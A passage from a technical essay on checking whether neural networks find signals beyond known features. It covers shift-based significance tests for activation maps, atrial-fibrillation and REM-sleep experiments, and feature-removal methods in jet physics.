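Suppose the averaged curve has a bump 1 second wide and 0.2 high, and each event time shifts by a random amount of up to 5 seconds in either direction. The bump then spreads over about 10 seconds, and its expected height falls to 0.02. Features of the curve that don't depend on exact timing stay roughly the same. For example, maps might be lower near the ends of a segment, where the network has recording on only one side. If most eye movements fell near the middle of their segments, the average would have a broad hump around time zero even if the network did not respond to them. A small shift would leave most of that hump in place, so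 the test can reveal it.

A flattened peak is weaker evidence than it may appear, because shifting the event times would also flatten a bump that arose by chance. With a limited number of events, the average of pure noise has bumps, and one may happen to lie at the landmark. Shifting removes that bump and produces others elsewhere. To count as evidence, the original peak must be taller than the bumps in the shifted averages, and a single shifted curve is not enough to establish that.

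The size of the shift determines which explanations the test can exclude. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* applies random shifts to the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a pair of nerve cells. Shifting one cell's spikes by up to a chosen amount destroys coincidences that depend on finer timing but preserves slower changes in how often the cells fire. Eye movements in REM sleep come in bursts, and brain activity may also change slowly over a burst. A shift of up to 1 second keeps most event times within the burst, so a peak that disappears must depend on the individual movements. A shift of up to 20 seconds moves many event times outside the burst, so a peak that disappears may reflect only the slower change. Reporting the result for several shift sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

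No shift can separate an eye movement from something else that happens at the same moment, such as an accompanying brain wave, because both move away from time zero together. The shifted averages also have all the limitations of the rescaled maps, including the missing sign and size.

### A proper chance baseline

Research on nerve cells shows how to turn the shifts into a statistical test. *A parameter-free statistical test for neuronal responsiveness* examines whether a cell's spikes are related to events such as the appearance of a picture. It measures the largest deviation from what an unresponsive cell would produce, then repeats the procedure many times with randomly shifted event times. *LatenZy*, a method for estimating how quickly a cell responds, also compares the largest deviation with those from shifted repeats, 100 by default. Every repeat needs to use its largest deviation because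 a researcher who looks for the highest point anywhere within 2 seconds of an eye movement has many chances to find a bump, and the baseline must allow the same number.

For the activation maps, the researcher would draw random event times, align, rescale and average as before, and record the height of the tallest peak in the chosen window. The researcher would repeat this 1,000 times. Suppose 12 of the random curves peak at least as high as the real one. Counting the real curve as one of the outcomes gives a probability of (12 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 1.3%.

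The random times should come from the same recordings as the real ones, because EEG differs between people and electrode contact varies. They should also come from the same sleep stage. Rapid eye movements are typical of REM sleep, so drawing random times from the whole night would compare REM with non-REM, and a difference could appear without any response to eye movements. *LatenZy* likewise uses the same stretches of data for the real and shifted times.

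Exchanging event times between segments meets these requirements. The researcher applies the eye-movement times from one REM segment to the map of another REM segment from the same sleeper. This preserves the number of events, their grouping into bursts and their positions within the 30 seconds. Drawing each time independently would break up the bursts. Because several eye movements in a burst share one map, the random averages would then be smoother than they should be, and the researcher could too easily call the real peak significant.

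Even a correct comparison of this kind applies only to the sleepers in the data. A pooled average can have a peak even when few of them do. If one of 20 equally long recordings has a peak of 0.4 and the other 19 have none, the average has a peak of 0.02. To draw conclusions about sleepers in general, the researcher should treat the recording, not the eye movement, as the unit of analysis.

Treating eye movements from the same sleeper as independent can make the standard error of the average peak far too small. Suppose 20 sleepers each make 200 eye movements. The height of the peak varies between sleepers with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between one sleeper's eye movements with a standard deviation of 0.30. If all 4,000 movements are treated as independent, the standard error of the average is √(0.10² + 0.30²) / √4,000, or 0.005, and a peak of 0.015 is three standard errors above zero.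 Because the movements come from only 20 sleepers, the correct standard error is √(0.10²/20 + 0.30²/4,000), or about 0.023, and the same peak is less than one standard error above zero. Reducing this error much would require more sleepers, since more eye movements from the same 20 would hardly change it.

The simplest solution is to calculate one averaged curve for each recording and compare its peak with the peaks from random times in that recording. If eye movements made no difference, the real peak would exceed the median of the random ones in about half the recordings, and would do so in 15 or more of 20 recordings only about 2% of the time. This count gives every sleeper equal weight, whereas an average over events gives the most weight to those who moved their eyes most often.

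## Two experiments on heart and sleep recordings

Beer and colleagues ran the test on heart and sleep recordings. Doctors already know which parts of a heart recording reveal atrial fibrillation, so the heart experiment could show whether the method finds them. The sleep experiment imitates an investigation in progress, with eye movements as the suspected signal. *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery* explains that no metric exists for the success of a discovery, so the researchers chose well-studied tasks where they could check the results against existing medical knowledge.

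### Two signs of atrial fibrillation

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltages the heart produces. A normal heartbeat starts in the atria, the two upper chambers, where an electrical impulse produces a small bump called the P-wave. The impulse then spreads through the ventricles, the larger lower chambers, and produces a group of sharp waves called the QRS complex. Its tallest point is the R-peak, and the time from one R-peak to the next is the RR interval.

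In atrial fibrillation, the electrical activity of the atria becomes disorganized. Doctors look for two signs of this, the lack of a distinct P-wave before each beat and RR intervals that vary unpredictably because impulses reach the ventricles at irregular times.

An R-peak stands out even in a poor recording, whereas a P-wave may be hardly larger than the noise. According to *A New AFIB Detection Method with Deep Neural Networks* (2026), most neural-network approaches to fibrillation use RR intervals, and P-waves are very difficult to detect because of their low amplitude. RR intervals and P-waves are therefore a good test of the method, since the stronger feature might mask the fainter one.

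The recordings came from a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet (2017), an online archive of medical recordings. Each lasts 30 to 60 seconds and comes from a single lead, which gives one view of the heart's voltage. The competition used four labels: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another abnormal rhythm, and too noisy to classify. Beer and colleagues reduced the task to fibrillation or no fibrillation. Of their 8,482 recordings, 771 showed fibrillation.

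They computed two sets of known features:

- **RR features** summarize the sequence of intervals by its median, standard deviation, root mean square, minimum, maximum and multiscale entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the sequence is over shorter and longer stretches.
- **P-wave features** are the maximum, standard deviation and energy of the voltage in the window before each R-peak where a P-wave should appear. The formulas need only the position of the window, so they give a value even when there is no P-wave.

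### Removing one sign at a time

Beer and colleagues trained four networks: a baseline, one constrained on the RR features, one constrained on the P-wave features, and one constrained on both sets. They then aligned the activation maps on the R-peaks and averaged them.

With the RR features removed, the averaged curve was almost smooth except for one clear peak. It lasted from about 300 to about 100 milliseconds before the R-peak, almost exactly where a P-wave should be. With the P-wave features removed instead, the activity moved toward the start of the R-peak. In both cases, removing one of the two signs doctors use left activity near the other.

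The first result is more convincing. A P-wave occurs at a definite place in each heartbeat, so we know where to look for a response to it. The R-peak alone determines the window's position, so we can still locate the window in fibrillation, where the P-wave is missing. The network may be responding to the absence of a wave, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested for their own maps.

An irregular rhythm is not located at any one point in the signal. A network needs at least three R-peaks to compare two intervals, so a single peak carries no information about regularity. A network that measures intervals would be expected to show activity near the R-peaks, but one that examines the shape of the QRS complex could produce the same curve. *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery* acknowledges that activation maps are suited mostly to local features of a signal's shape. It is correspondingly cautious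 about the second result, saying that the increase near the R-peak "seems to reflect" a shift in the representation.

Removing the RR features also leaves some information about rhythm available. Suppose one heart slows down once, with intervals of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 seconds, and another has the same six intervals in alternating order. The median, standard deviation, root mean square, minimum and maximum are the same for both, so only the entropy could distinguish them. The constrained network's activity peaks in the P-wave window, but some of that activity could still depend on the timing of the surrounding beats.

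### How little the constrained representations predicted

A separate network predicted fibrillation from the representation alone with 94% accuracy for the baseline and 57%, 58% and 52% for the three constrained networks.

The relevant chance level for these figures is about 50%. Beer and colleagues duplicated the fibrillation recordings, and ten copies of each would make 7,710, almost exactly the number of other recordings. Training on equal categories doesn't favor either answer. In the original mix of recordings, a program that never answered "fibrillation" would be right 90.9% of the time.

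Beer and colleagues concluded from this that networks trained to detect atrial fibrillation are probably rediscovering known features. That is a reasonable interpretation of the fall from 94% to nearly chance, provided the penalty did not also remove useful information beyond those features. The experiment showed no sign of a strong cue that cardiologists have overlooked.

The same figures limit what we can conclude from the peak in the P-wave window. A missing P-wave is one of the two main signs of fibrillation, so a network that had switched to using it well should predict the label well, but no constrained representation reached 60%. The network was active in the P-wave window, but that activity contributed little to telling the two categories apart. The averaged map could not show this because rescaling gives weak and strong responses the same height.

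### Heartbeats, recordings and duplicates

Beer and colleagues used t-tests as evidence for the shifts in activation. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation expected by chance, and its result depends heavily on the number of separate observations. Beer and colleagues counted 3,839 heartbeats as separate observations, although the beats came from far fewer recordings.

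The size of the problem can be estimated. They held out 15% of the data for testing, which would include about 116 of the 771 fibrillation recordings. If all the heartbeats came from those, each recording supplied about 33. Beats from one recording share the same heart, electrodes and noise, so their maps resemble each other. For m beats per recording and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of independent observations is roughly

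n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 3,839, m = 33 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, this gives about 360. The correct standard error would then be about 3.3 times the one from a t-test on individual beats, so a difference that appeared to be six standard errors from zero would be less than two standard errors from zero. The actual correlation could be higher or lower.

The paper also leaves unclear whether Beer and colleagues duplicated recordings before or after dividing the data into training and test sets. If they duplicated them first and divided at random, nearly every fibrillation recording in the test set would have an identical copy in the training set. Even if training used only half the data, the chance that at least one of a recording's nine other copies would be in the training set is 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8%. The network could then score well by recognizing recordings it had already seen.

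The number of heartbeats suggests that this did not happen. With ten copies of each recording, the test set would have about 1,157 fibrillation recordings, and the 3,839 heartbeats would average only about three per recording. Without copies, there would be 116 recordings averaging about 33 heartbeats each, which is the number in a 30-second recording at 66 beats per minute. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers could have selected only some of the beats.

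Shared copies could inflate the baseline's 94%, but they would tend to raise the constrained networks' scores too, so they do not explain why those scores were so low.

### Which waves later heart networks rely on

Researchers have since examined other fibrillation detectors with activation maps, and the results point to both signs. Most used Grad-CAM, a variant of the class activation map that takes its weights from the gradient of the class score, so it works with more types of network.

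In *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026), the maps for fibrillation recordings were consistently high in the P-wave region. The maps for normal recordings were spread over the whole heartbeat, with no dominant region. This is consistent with a network that detects the loss of the P-wave. The maps had a lower resolution than the recordings, and stretching them to match may have shifted them slightly, according to the paper.

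*HeartBeatAI* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In that network, the highlighted areas for fibrillation extended across the RR intervals instead of concentrating on particular waves, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to rhythm. For premature ventricular beats, which have a broad and abnormal shape, the same method highlighted the abnormal waves. Since the method can produce a narrow response, the wide one in fibrillation is probably not just due to poor resolution. The researchers did not measure how well the maps matched wave boundaries marked by cardiologists.

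The choice of map can change the answer even for a single network. *ExECG* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, applied six methods to one fibrillation detector. Four highlighted the P-wave region, while the other two, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++, highlighted different parts of the signal. The paper takes the agreement among the four as a sign that the detector relies on P-waves. But the four are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent methods would be. One is Grad-CAM, another combines Grad-CAM with a second map, a third is a plain gradient map, and the fourth averages such gradient maps over noisy copies of the input.

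Differences in the recordings may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The *ExECG* detector received 10 seconds of ECG from 12 leads. At 72 beats per minute, that is about 12 beats and 11 intervals, which is a short sample for judging irregularity, but the 12 leads give more chances to detect a P-wave. A one-minute recording from a single lead has about 71 intervals and only one view of each P-wave. A network therefore gains more from using P-waves when it is trained on short 12-lead recordings than on longer single-lead ones.

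Altering the ECG would give a more direct answer than another map. A researcher could erase the P-waves from normal recordings without moving any beats, or make the beats in fibrillation recordings regular without adding P-waves, and record how the scores change. Dai and colleagues used a related approach with a classifier that distinguishes five classes of heartbeat, using recordings from 47 people. They searched for the smallest changes to the signal that would reduce the classifier's accuracy, and found some in subtle features of the QRS complex that may be invisible to the eye. Their task was not detecting fibrillation, but their method measures the effect on the prediction, which none of the three sets of maps does.

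### The eye-movement experiment

For the sleep experiment, Beer and colleagues used 187,358 segments of 30 seconds (about 1,560 hours) and located 5,556 rapid eye movements. The constrained network had to exclude the share of power in the four frequency bands.

| | Baseline network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| R² for predicting band power from the representation | 0.72 | −0.037 |
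| Averaged map at eye movements | Noise | Distinct peak |

In the removal check, a model using the baseline representation accounted for 72% of the variation in band power, but with the constrained representation it did slightly worse than always guessing the mean. The baseline network had therefore encoded a great deal about band power without receiving it as an input.

Accuracy hardly changed, but the constrained network could still use the band powers at its final layer. The significance of an accuracy near 90% also depends on the mix of sleep stages. REM made up 12.4% of the segments from the ten healthy sleepers in the study by Hu and colleagues, so a program that never labeled a segment REM would be right 87.6% of the time.

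Beer and colleagues conclude from the peak that the method can direct a researcher toward patterns that would otherwise stay hidden. This claim about finding leads is more modest than the claim that an ordinary sleep classifier relies on eye movements.

They report no significance test for the eye-movement peak, which is the sleep experiment's central result. The number of events makes simple noise a less likely explanation than it would be in a small sample. A value between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average over 5,556 eye movements would have a standard error of at most 0.007 if they were independent. A peak of 0.05 would be far outside that range. But the eye movements are not independent, so this bound does not apply. The heart experiment does have significance tests, but they overstate the amount of data.

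### Slow waves and sleep spindles

Beer and colleagues also averaged the maps around two brain waves that specialists use to recognize non-REM sleep. Slow waves are large, low-frequency oscillations typical of deep sleep. Sleep spindles are roughly one-second bursts of faster oscillation, at about 11 to 16 cycles per second. After they removed band power, activation at the slow waves became noisy, but activation at the spindles remained.

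This difference makes sense given what the known features measure. Slow waves belong to the delta band and can fill much of a deep-sleep segment, so delta power almost directly measures the amount of slow-wave activity in it. A network that may not encode delta power gains little from responding to slow waves.

A spindle has much less effect on the power of a whole segment. Suppose one lasts a second and triples the amplitude in its frequency range. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so it rises ninefold for one second out of 30, which raises the segment's average by only 27%. Ordinary differences between sleepers could easily hide that increase. A network can therefore respond to spindles while its representation reveals little about band power.

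The two comparisons help to show that the penalty acted selectively. If all event-related activity had disappeared, the constraint might have damaged the network. If the response to slow waves had survived intact, one would suspect that the removal had failed despite the low R². But neither comparison shows how often a peak appears at events unrelated to sleep stage. Heartbeats could be used to test this, because they often leave a small trace in the EEG and continue in every stage of sleep. If a constrained network also produced a new peak at each heartbeat, that would cast doubt on the peak at eye movements.

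Beer and colleagues leave specialists to interpret such peaks. An averaged map shows when activity rises, but according to *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery*, an expert must still identify the pattern there and turn it into a formula or a scientific explanation. The blog post calls this the real challenge, which the method does not come close to solving.

The paper gives the training length as 100 passes through the data in its main text and 200 in its appendix, so anyone repeating the work would also have to choose between them. Such a difference can matter, as it did in Simai and colleagues' experiments on biographies.

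### Later evidence on eye movements in the EEG

Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer several reasons to think that a sleep network could detect eye movements in the EEG, but they give little direct evidence that networks trained on EEG alone do so.

*NeuroSleepNet* (Dip, Motin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the original conjecture. Its network receives only EEG, one 30-second segment at a time, and uses attention, which weights each part of the input when combining information. In REM segments, high weights fell on visible rapid eye movements. However, the evidence consists of a few chosen examples, and the timing is coarse. The network twice shortens its input by a factor of 12, so at 100 samples per second, successive positions are 1.44 seconds apart. Eye movements often occur in quick succession during REM sleep, so a high weight could easily coincide with one by chance. Averaging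 the weights around thousands of eye movements located in an EOG would show whether the examples are typical.

Grieger, Raskob and colleagues (2025), in *AnySleep*, changed the inputs of U-Sleep, an existing network that expects one EEG and one EOG channel. Swapping the two channels lowered its F1 score, averaged over the sleep stages, by 0.16 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the EOG with a second EEG channel lowered the score less, particularly when that channel came from the front of the head. The researchers infer that U-Sleep can partly use eye-movement information in the frontal EEG.

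That inference supports the idea that the trace exists and resembles an EOG closely enough for a network to use. It does not extend to a network like that of Beer and colleagues, because U-Sleep had learned what eye movements look like from real EOG recordings. A network trained only on EEG would have to learn this from a much fainter trace, using only the sleep-stage labels.

Grieger and colleagues' own network, AnySleep, accepts any combination of EEG and EOG channels. They trained and evaluated it on 20,589 overnight recordings. Its average F1 score was 0.760 with the best pairs of channels and 0.710 with a single channel from the back of the head, where traces of eye movements should be weak. Replacing the EOG with another EEG channel lowered the score slightly but consistently. A network evidently does not need a strong eye-movement signal to stage sleep fairly well, although these averages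 cover all stages and the loss for REM could be larger.

Hu and colleagues report REM separately, and their full results make the findings even harder to interpret. The table shows the F1 score for REM, out of 100, for each EEG channel alone and combined with an EOG channel from beside the left or right eye.

| EEG electrode | EEG alone | With left EOG | With right EOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left (F3) | 34.5 | 73.6 | 60.7 |
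| Front right (F4) | 26.4 | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| Center left (C3) | 53.5 | 66.7 | 55.2 |
| Center right (C4) | 52.1 | 70.2 | 65.2 |
| Back left (O1) | 64.4 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| Back right (O2) | 45.5 | 65.9 | 45.4 |

The best EEG channel for REM was at the back of the head, and adding an EOG channel raised its score by only about two points. The left frontal channel's score more than doubled when it was paired with the left EOG, although the EOG should have added little if the network had already been detecting eye movements in the EEG. There are too few data to settle the matter. The two electrodes at the back of the head mirror each other's positions, yet their scores differ by 19 points, so results can vary by that much for reasons unrelated to distance from the eyes.

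Staging methods that use features computed by formulas also benefit from an EOG. *An Effective and Interpretable Sleep Stage Classification Approach* reports that adding EOG features to EEG features raised the F1 score for REM from 77.5 to 84.1, so the EEG features missed some of the information in the EOG. This result doesn't show whether a network could recover that information from the raw EEG, which may contain traces of it that the formulas discard.

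A network that receives an EOG may still depend more on another channel. In *SleepStageNet*, a network with EEG, EOG and chin-muscle channels, setting the C4 channel to zero lowered agreement with human scorers by 0.096 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Setting either EOG channel to zero lowered it by 0.044 or 0.033. Each EOG test left the other EOG channel in place, so these two figures probably understate the importance of eye movements. Removing both at once would be a fairer comparison.

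Much of this work is limited by sleep datasets that have a label for every 30 seconds but no expert marks for individual events. *Sleep Stage Classification across Heterogeneous EEG/EOG Channels with Multi-Channel Differential Transformer* (2025) describes high attention at what appears to be a blink in the EOG and at sawtooth waves, a brain wave typical of REM sleep. It notes that the physiological meaning of such attention maps still needs checking against clinically annotated data. *SleepStageNet* calls its own maps qualitative for the same reason.

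## The same test in particle physics

Particle physicists ran a similar test five years before the sleep experiment. In *Jet-Images* (2015), de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues trained networks to identify particles from images, removed features that physicists already knew, and found that the networks still did better than chance. As an extra step, they computed a quantity designed to measure the suspected signal and compared it with the remaining performance.

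### W jets and ordinary jets

High-energy collisions between protons produce quarks and gluons, each of which creates a narrow spray of particles called a jet. These collisions can also create a W boson, a heavy particle that often decays into two quarks. If the boson is moving fast enough, the two sprays overlap and a detector records a single jet with two dense cores. Ordinary jets, which come from a single quark or gluon, are far more common and typically have one core.

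De Oliveira and colleagues simulated millions of jets of both kinds. They turned each jet into a 25-by-25-pixel image in which each pixel's brightness shows how much energy the particles deposited there. They shifted each image to put the most energetic core at the center, rotated it to put the second core directly below, and flipped it if necessary so that the right half contained more energy. The cores of a W jet are then about six pixels apart. The region between them is in roughly the same place in every image, so it can serve as the landmark.

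They removed two known features:

- **Jet mass** is a formula applied to the energies and directions of the particles. For a W jet it should be close to the mass of the W boson, about 80 GeV (physicists express mass in units of energy). Ordinary jets have a broad range of masses.
- **N-subjettiness**, in the form used here, measures how much better two cores describe the jet than one. It is the ratio τ₂/τ₁, where τ_N is the average distance from the particles to the nearest of N axes, with energetic particles counting more. Two equal cores 0.6 apart give a τ₁ of about 0.3. If the particles lie on average 0.05 from their own core, τ₂ is 0.05 and the ratio is about 0.17. A single diffuse core gives a ratio closer to 1.

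The suspected signal was color flow. Color is the charge of the strong force, which acts on quarks and gluons. A W boson has no color, so its two quarks are linked to each other, and most of their additional radiation falls between the two cores. A gluon has color, and its radiation spreads more widely around the cores. The networks received no measure of color flow, and the labels gave only the type of jet.

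De Oliveira and colleagues also combined each known feature with a network's output to check whether the network had already learned that feature. Adding n-subjettiness did not improve the classification, which suggests that the networks had already extracted its useful information. Classification did improve when the mass was added, so the networks had not fully learned the most obvious property of a W boson.

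### Removing features from the data

Beer and colleagues removed known features from the representation with an HSIC penalty. De Oliveira and colleagues changed the data instead, giving each jet a weight so that mass, n-subjettiness and momentum had the same joint distribution in both classes. The weight is the inverse of the number of similar jets in the same class. This example uses mass alone:

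| | Mass of 75–85 GeV | Other masses |
|---|---|---|
| W jets | 80 jets, weight 1/80 | 20 jets, weight 1/20 |
| Ordinary jets | 30 jets, weight 1/30 | 70 jets, weight 1/70 |

The total weight in every cell is 1, so a jet's column no longer helps to predict its class. Any difference in radiation between W jets and ordinary jets of the same mass remains.

Reweighting makes the data less informative because a few jets with large weights can dominate an average. The usual estimate of the effective number of examples is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 64 for the 100 W jets in the table and 84 for the 100 ordinary jets.

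The mass also remains in the image, and a network may still use it together with something else. De Oliveira and colleagues mention an example in which two independent quantities are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third is their product. Neither quantity alone predicts the product, but together they determine it.

In *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026) observed such a combination in practice. They trained a network to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets after matching the two classes in momentum. Gluon jets tend to contain more particles, but the number at which the two types are equally likely rises with momentum, from about 23 to about 35 over the range they studied. The network learned this shift, so it was using momentum even though momentum alone could not predict the class. A classifier that still performs well after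 reweighting may therefore still depend on the removed features.

When de Oliveira and colleagues applied the weights, the networks they had already trained did much worse, but still clearly better than chance. A network trained with the weights did better than those networks.

Their second method kept only jets in a narrow window, with a mass of 79 to 81 GeV, an n-subjettiness of 0.19 to 0.21 and a momentum of 250 to 255 GeV. The known features barely vary in this window, so they can't separate the classes. This method needs no artificial weights, and the networks again beat chance. However, the result applies only to a small group of jets, all of which look much like W jets.

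A narrow window can also leave a difference in another known feature. Among these jets, the two cores were slightly farther apart in ordinary jets than in W jets, because ordinary jets need a wider angle to reach the required mass. Physicists already use this distance to recognize W jets, so it may account for some of the remaining performance.

### Where the remaining information lies

To find where in the image this information lay, de Oliveira and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pixel's brightness and the network's output across many jets. In the narrow window, the correlations followed the pattern that color flow predicts, in which the region joining the cores differs from the region around them. With the reweighted data, the area to the right of the cores stood out more when the network had also been trained with the weights.

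Unlike a class activation map, a pixel correlation map refers directly to positions in the input, so the size of the receptive field does not blur it. But the correlation doesn't show that the network uses the pixel. De Oliveira and colleagues combined W jets and ordinary jets in each map, so any pixel that differs between the classes will tend to correlate with the output of any network that can tell them apart.

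Suppose a pixel's brightness has a correlation of 0.3 with the class, and the network's output has a correlation of 0.4 with it. Even if brightness and output are unrelated within each class, their correlation in the combined data is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with joined pictures, the photographs would have shown such a correlation with the networks' output even though the networks ignored them.

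Calculating the correlations separately for W jets and for ordinary jets would remove this effect. Neighboring pixels would still be correlated, so a pixel could stand out because the network uses the one next to it.

### Measuring color flow directly

The next step did not depend on interpreting a map. Physicists had already designed a quantity to measure color flow, the jet pull angle, and de Oliveira and colleagues applied it to the two cores. For each core, they computed a pull vector:

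v = (1/p) Σᵢ pᵢ |rᵢ| rᵢ.

Here p is the core's momentum across the beam, pᵢ is the same quantity for particle i, and rᵢ is the arrow from the center of the core to that particle. A particle twice as far away counts four times as much, so the vector mainly reflects the faint outer radiation. The pull angle is the angle between this vector and the line to the other core. As *Identifying the Quantum Properties of Hadronic Resonances using Machine Learning* (2021) explains, the angles should cluster around zero when the two quarks are linked by color and be more evenly spread when they are not.

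Measurements of real collisions support this interpretation. The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider measured pull angles in jets from W bosons. *Measurement of colour flow with the jet pull angle* (2015) reports that the data matched a W boson without color and disfavored a colored alternative by more than three standard deviations. An earlier experiment, DØ, was not precise enough to distinguish the two cases, according to *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (2016).

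With the reweighted jets, the pull angles alone separated the classes well enough to account for a significant part of the networks' remaining performance. But the networks did better, especially the one trained with the weights. They also outperformed the pull angles in the narrow window.

The shortfall may arise because the networks used something other than color flow, or because the pull angle is an incomplete measure of it. Later work supports the second possibility. In *An Optimal Observable for Color Singlet Identification* (2020), Buckley, Callea and colleagues derived a new measure, the jet color ring, from the theoretical probabilities of radiation with and without a color link. In the simulations in *Colouring the Higgs boson* (2021), it outperformed the pull angle at identifying Higgs bosons, which also have no color. *Calculating Pull for Non-Singlet Jets* (2019) had suggested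 that better measures of this kind might explain the color information that networks find beyond pull. Applying the color ring to the reweighted W jets would show how much of the shortfall it removes.

The pull-angle result shows that color flow helps to distinguish the jets after the known features are removed. It doesn't show that the networks use color flow, since they could reach a higher score in another way. De Oliveira and colleagues' method for mass would help to test this by adding the pull angle to a network's output. If the classification did not improve, the output would probably already include the pull angle's information.

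The sleep experiment has no equivalent of the pull-angle comparison, but the EOG would make one possible. A researcher could count the eye movements in each segment and compare how well the count and the constrained representation predict REM sleep.

### Removing features until nothing remains

Another way to study the shortfall is to remove the new quantity too and train again. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, did this repeatedly by reweighting, and called the procedure planing, after the woodworking technique for smoothing a surface. After each removal they trained a new network and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen signal example higher than a randomly chosen background example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

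They also compared a deep network with a linear one, which can only use a weighted sum of its inputs. If both do equally well, the remaining information is probably linear.

The first test used artificial data with three coordinates. The background was uniform, while the signal was denser inside a circle in the x–y plane and became denser as z increased. The second test used simulated collisions that produced an electron and a positron. The network had to classify each pair as coming from a Z′, a hypothetical heavy particle, or from a photon. For the version of the Z′ described here, pairs from the two sources differ only in their combined mass.

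| Data | Feature removed | Linear network's AUC | Deep network's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | None | 0.613 | 0.812 |
| Artificial | Distance from the circle's center | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Artificial | Distance and z | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Z′ | None | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Z′ | Mass | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Removing the distance lowered the deep network's AUC to that of the linear network, as expected if only the linear trend in z remained. Removing z as well left nothing to learn, whereas for this Z′, removing mass alone was enough to do that.

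Chang and colleagues then simulated a Z′ that interacts only with left-handed particles, which adds a difference in the directions of the electron and positron. After they removed mass, a linear network still reached an AUC of 0.627. Its output correlated at 0.90 with the difference in the two particles' rapidities, a measure of how closely each one follows the beam. Removing the rapidity difference as well as mass lowered the AUC to 0.524 for a linear network and 0.532 for a deep one.

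Those last values are close to 0.5, but not equal to it. The deep network's AUC varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.0025, so 0.532 is about 13 standard deviations above chance. Chang and colleagues suggest that the excess could be real information about the two rapidities or noise from sorting the events into bins when computing the weights. Their artificial data give a rough size for the binning effect. With distance and z removed, the linear network should have had nothing to learn, yet its AUC was 0.508, five standard deviations above 0.5. The deep network's excess of about 0.03 is larger than this 0.008, so binning may not explain all of it.

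An AUC of 0.5 is convincing evidence that no information remains only if the network could have found it. Chang and colleagues tested this before the removal by giving the deep network the mass as an extra input. Its AUC rose only from 0.9885 to 0.9890, so it had already learned nearly everything about mass from the raw measurements. The later fall to 0.494 is therefore less likely to be due to a failure to learn, although the network could still have missed weaker cues.

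The procedure becomes impractical with many features. With 20 bins per feature, three features need 8,000 bins and six need 64 million, eight times the number of jets de Oliveira and colleagues had for training. Chang and colleagues suggested training a network to compute the weights instead.

Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri (2025), in *Reweighting and Analysing Event Generator Systematics by Neural Networks on High-Level Features*, used networks in this way to make jets from one simulator match those from another. The method worked well for ordinary jets, but for top-quark jets that resembled ordinary jets, the weighted numbers were still off by about 10% or 20%, depending on the network. A trained network avoids the bins, but its weights may be poor where examples are rare.

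### Can known quantities match the networks?

Physicists have since approached the question by giving a simple model a fuller set of known quantities, instead of removing them, and comparing the model with a network that receives the raw jet.

*Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Moore, Nordström and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to top quarks, whose jets usually have three cores. A network that received only mass and a large set of n-subjettiness values performed almost as well as an image network that also received the mass, and the two networks' outputs were highly correlated. Moore and colleagues say their study shows what information the image network can be using, which they consider a narrower question than what it has learned.

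Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, studied the classification of W jets. Six known quantities gave an AUC of 0.9504, and an image network gave 0.9531. They searched 7,545 formulas for one that matched the image network's ranking of jets where the six quantities disagreed with it. Adding the best formula to the six quantities raised their AUC to 0.9528, almost equal to the image network's.

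However, adding the formula did not make the two models' decisions more similar. Given one W jet and one ordinary jet, the models agreed on the ranking 97.1% of the time both before and after the addition. The number of particles in the jet also closed most of the gap, with an AUC of 0.9525, even though it contains no information about where the particles are. The best formula, by contrast, emphasizes energetic particles and the small angles between them. Matching a network's accuracy therefore doesn't identify the signal it uses.

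*Jet Classification Using High-Level Features from Anatomy of Top Jets* (Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri, 2023) compared the Particle Transformer, a leading jet classifier, with a model given mass, energy correlations, particle counts and measures of the jet's shape. The table lists AUCs from these studies and from Budhraja and colleagues.

| Task | Study | Known quantities | Network given the raw jet |
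|---|---|---|---|
| Top or ordinary jet | Moore and colleagues | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| W or ordinary jet, six quantities | Faucett and colleagues | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Top or ordinary jet | Furuichi and colleagues, 2023 | 0.943 | 0.944 |
| Top jet from one simulator or another | Furuichi and colleagues, 2023 | 0.605 | 0.627 |
| Quark or gluon jet, lowest momentum | Budhraja and colleagues | 0.807 | 0.842 |

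Furuichi and colleagues also removed the known quantities from a network's output without changing the data. If the network gives odds of 4 to 1 for a top jet and the model with known quantities gives 2 to 1, the remaining factor is 2. They used this factor as a score for distinguishing top jets from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.48 ± 0.02, so they found no useful remainder. The same comparison between two training runs of the Particle Transformer gave 0.52 ± 0.05, so the test could easily miss a small remainder.

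For distinguishing top jets made by two simulators, Pythia and Herwig, the factor had an AUC of 0.546 ± 0.003. The known quantities missed something about those jets, which the 2025 study traced to correlations among energetic particles close together. The same quantities can be nearly sufficient for one task and insufficient for another. The result also shows that simulators produce recognizably different jets, so a cue found only in simulated data may not exist in nature.

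Known quantities explain much less of the difference between quark and gluon jets. In the lowest momentum range that Budhraja and colleagues studied, particle count alone gave an AUC of 0.787. Five more quantities raised it to 0.807, about a third of the way to the network's 0.842. Part of the remaining gap may be because the network also received each particle's type, which the six quantities do not include.

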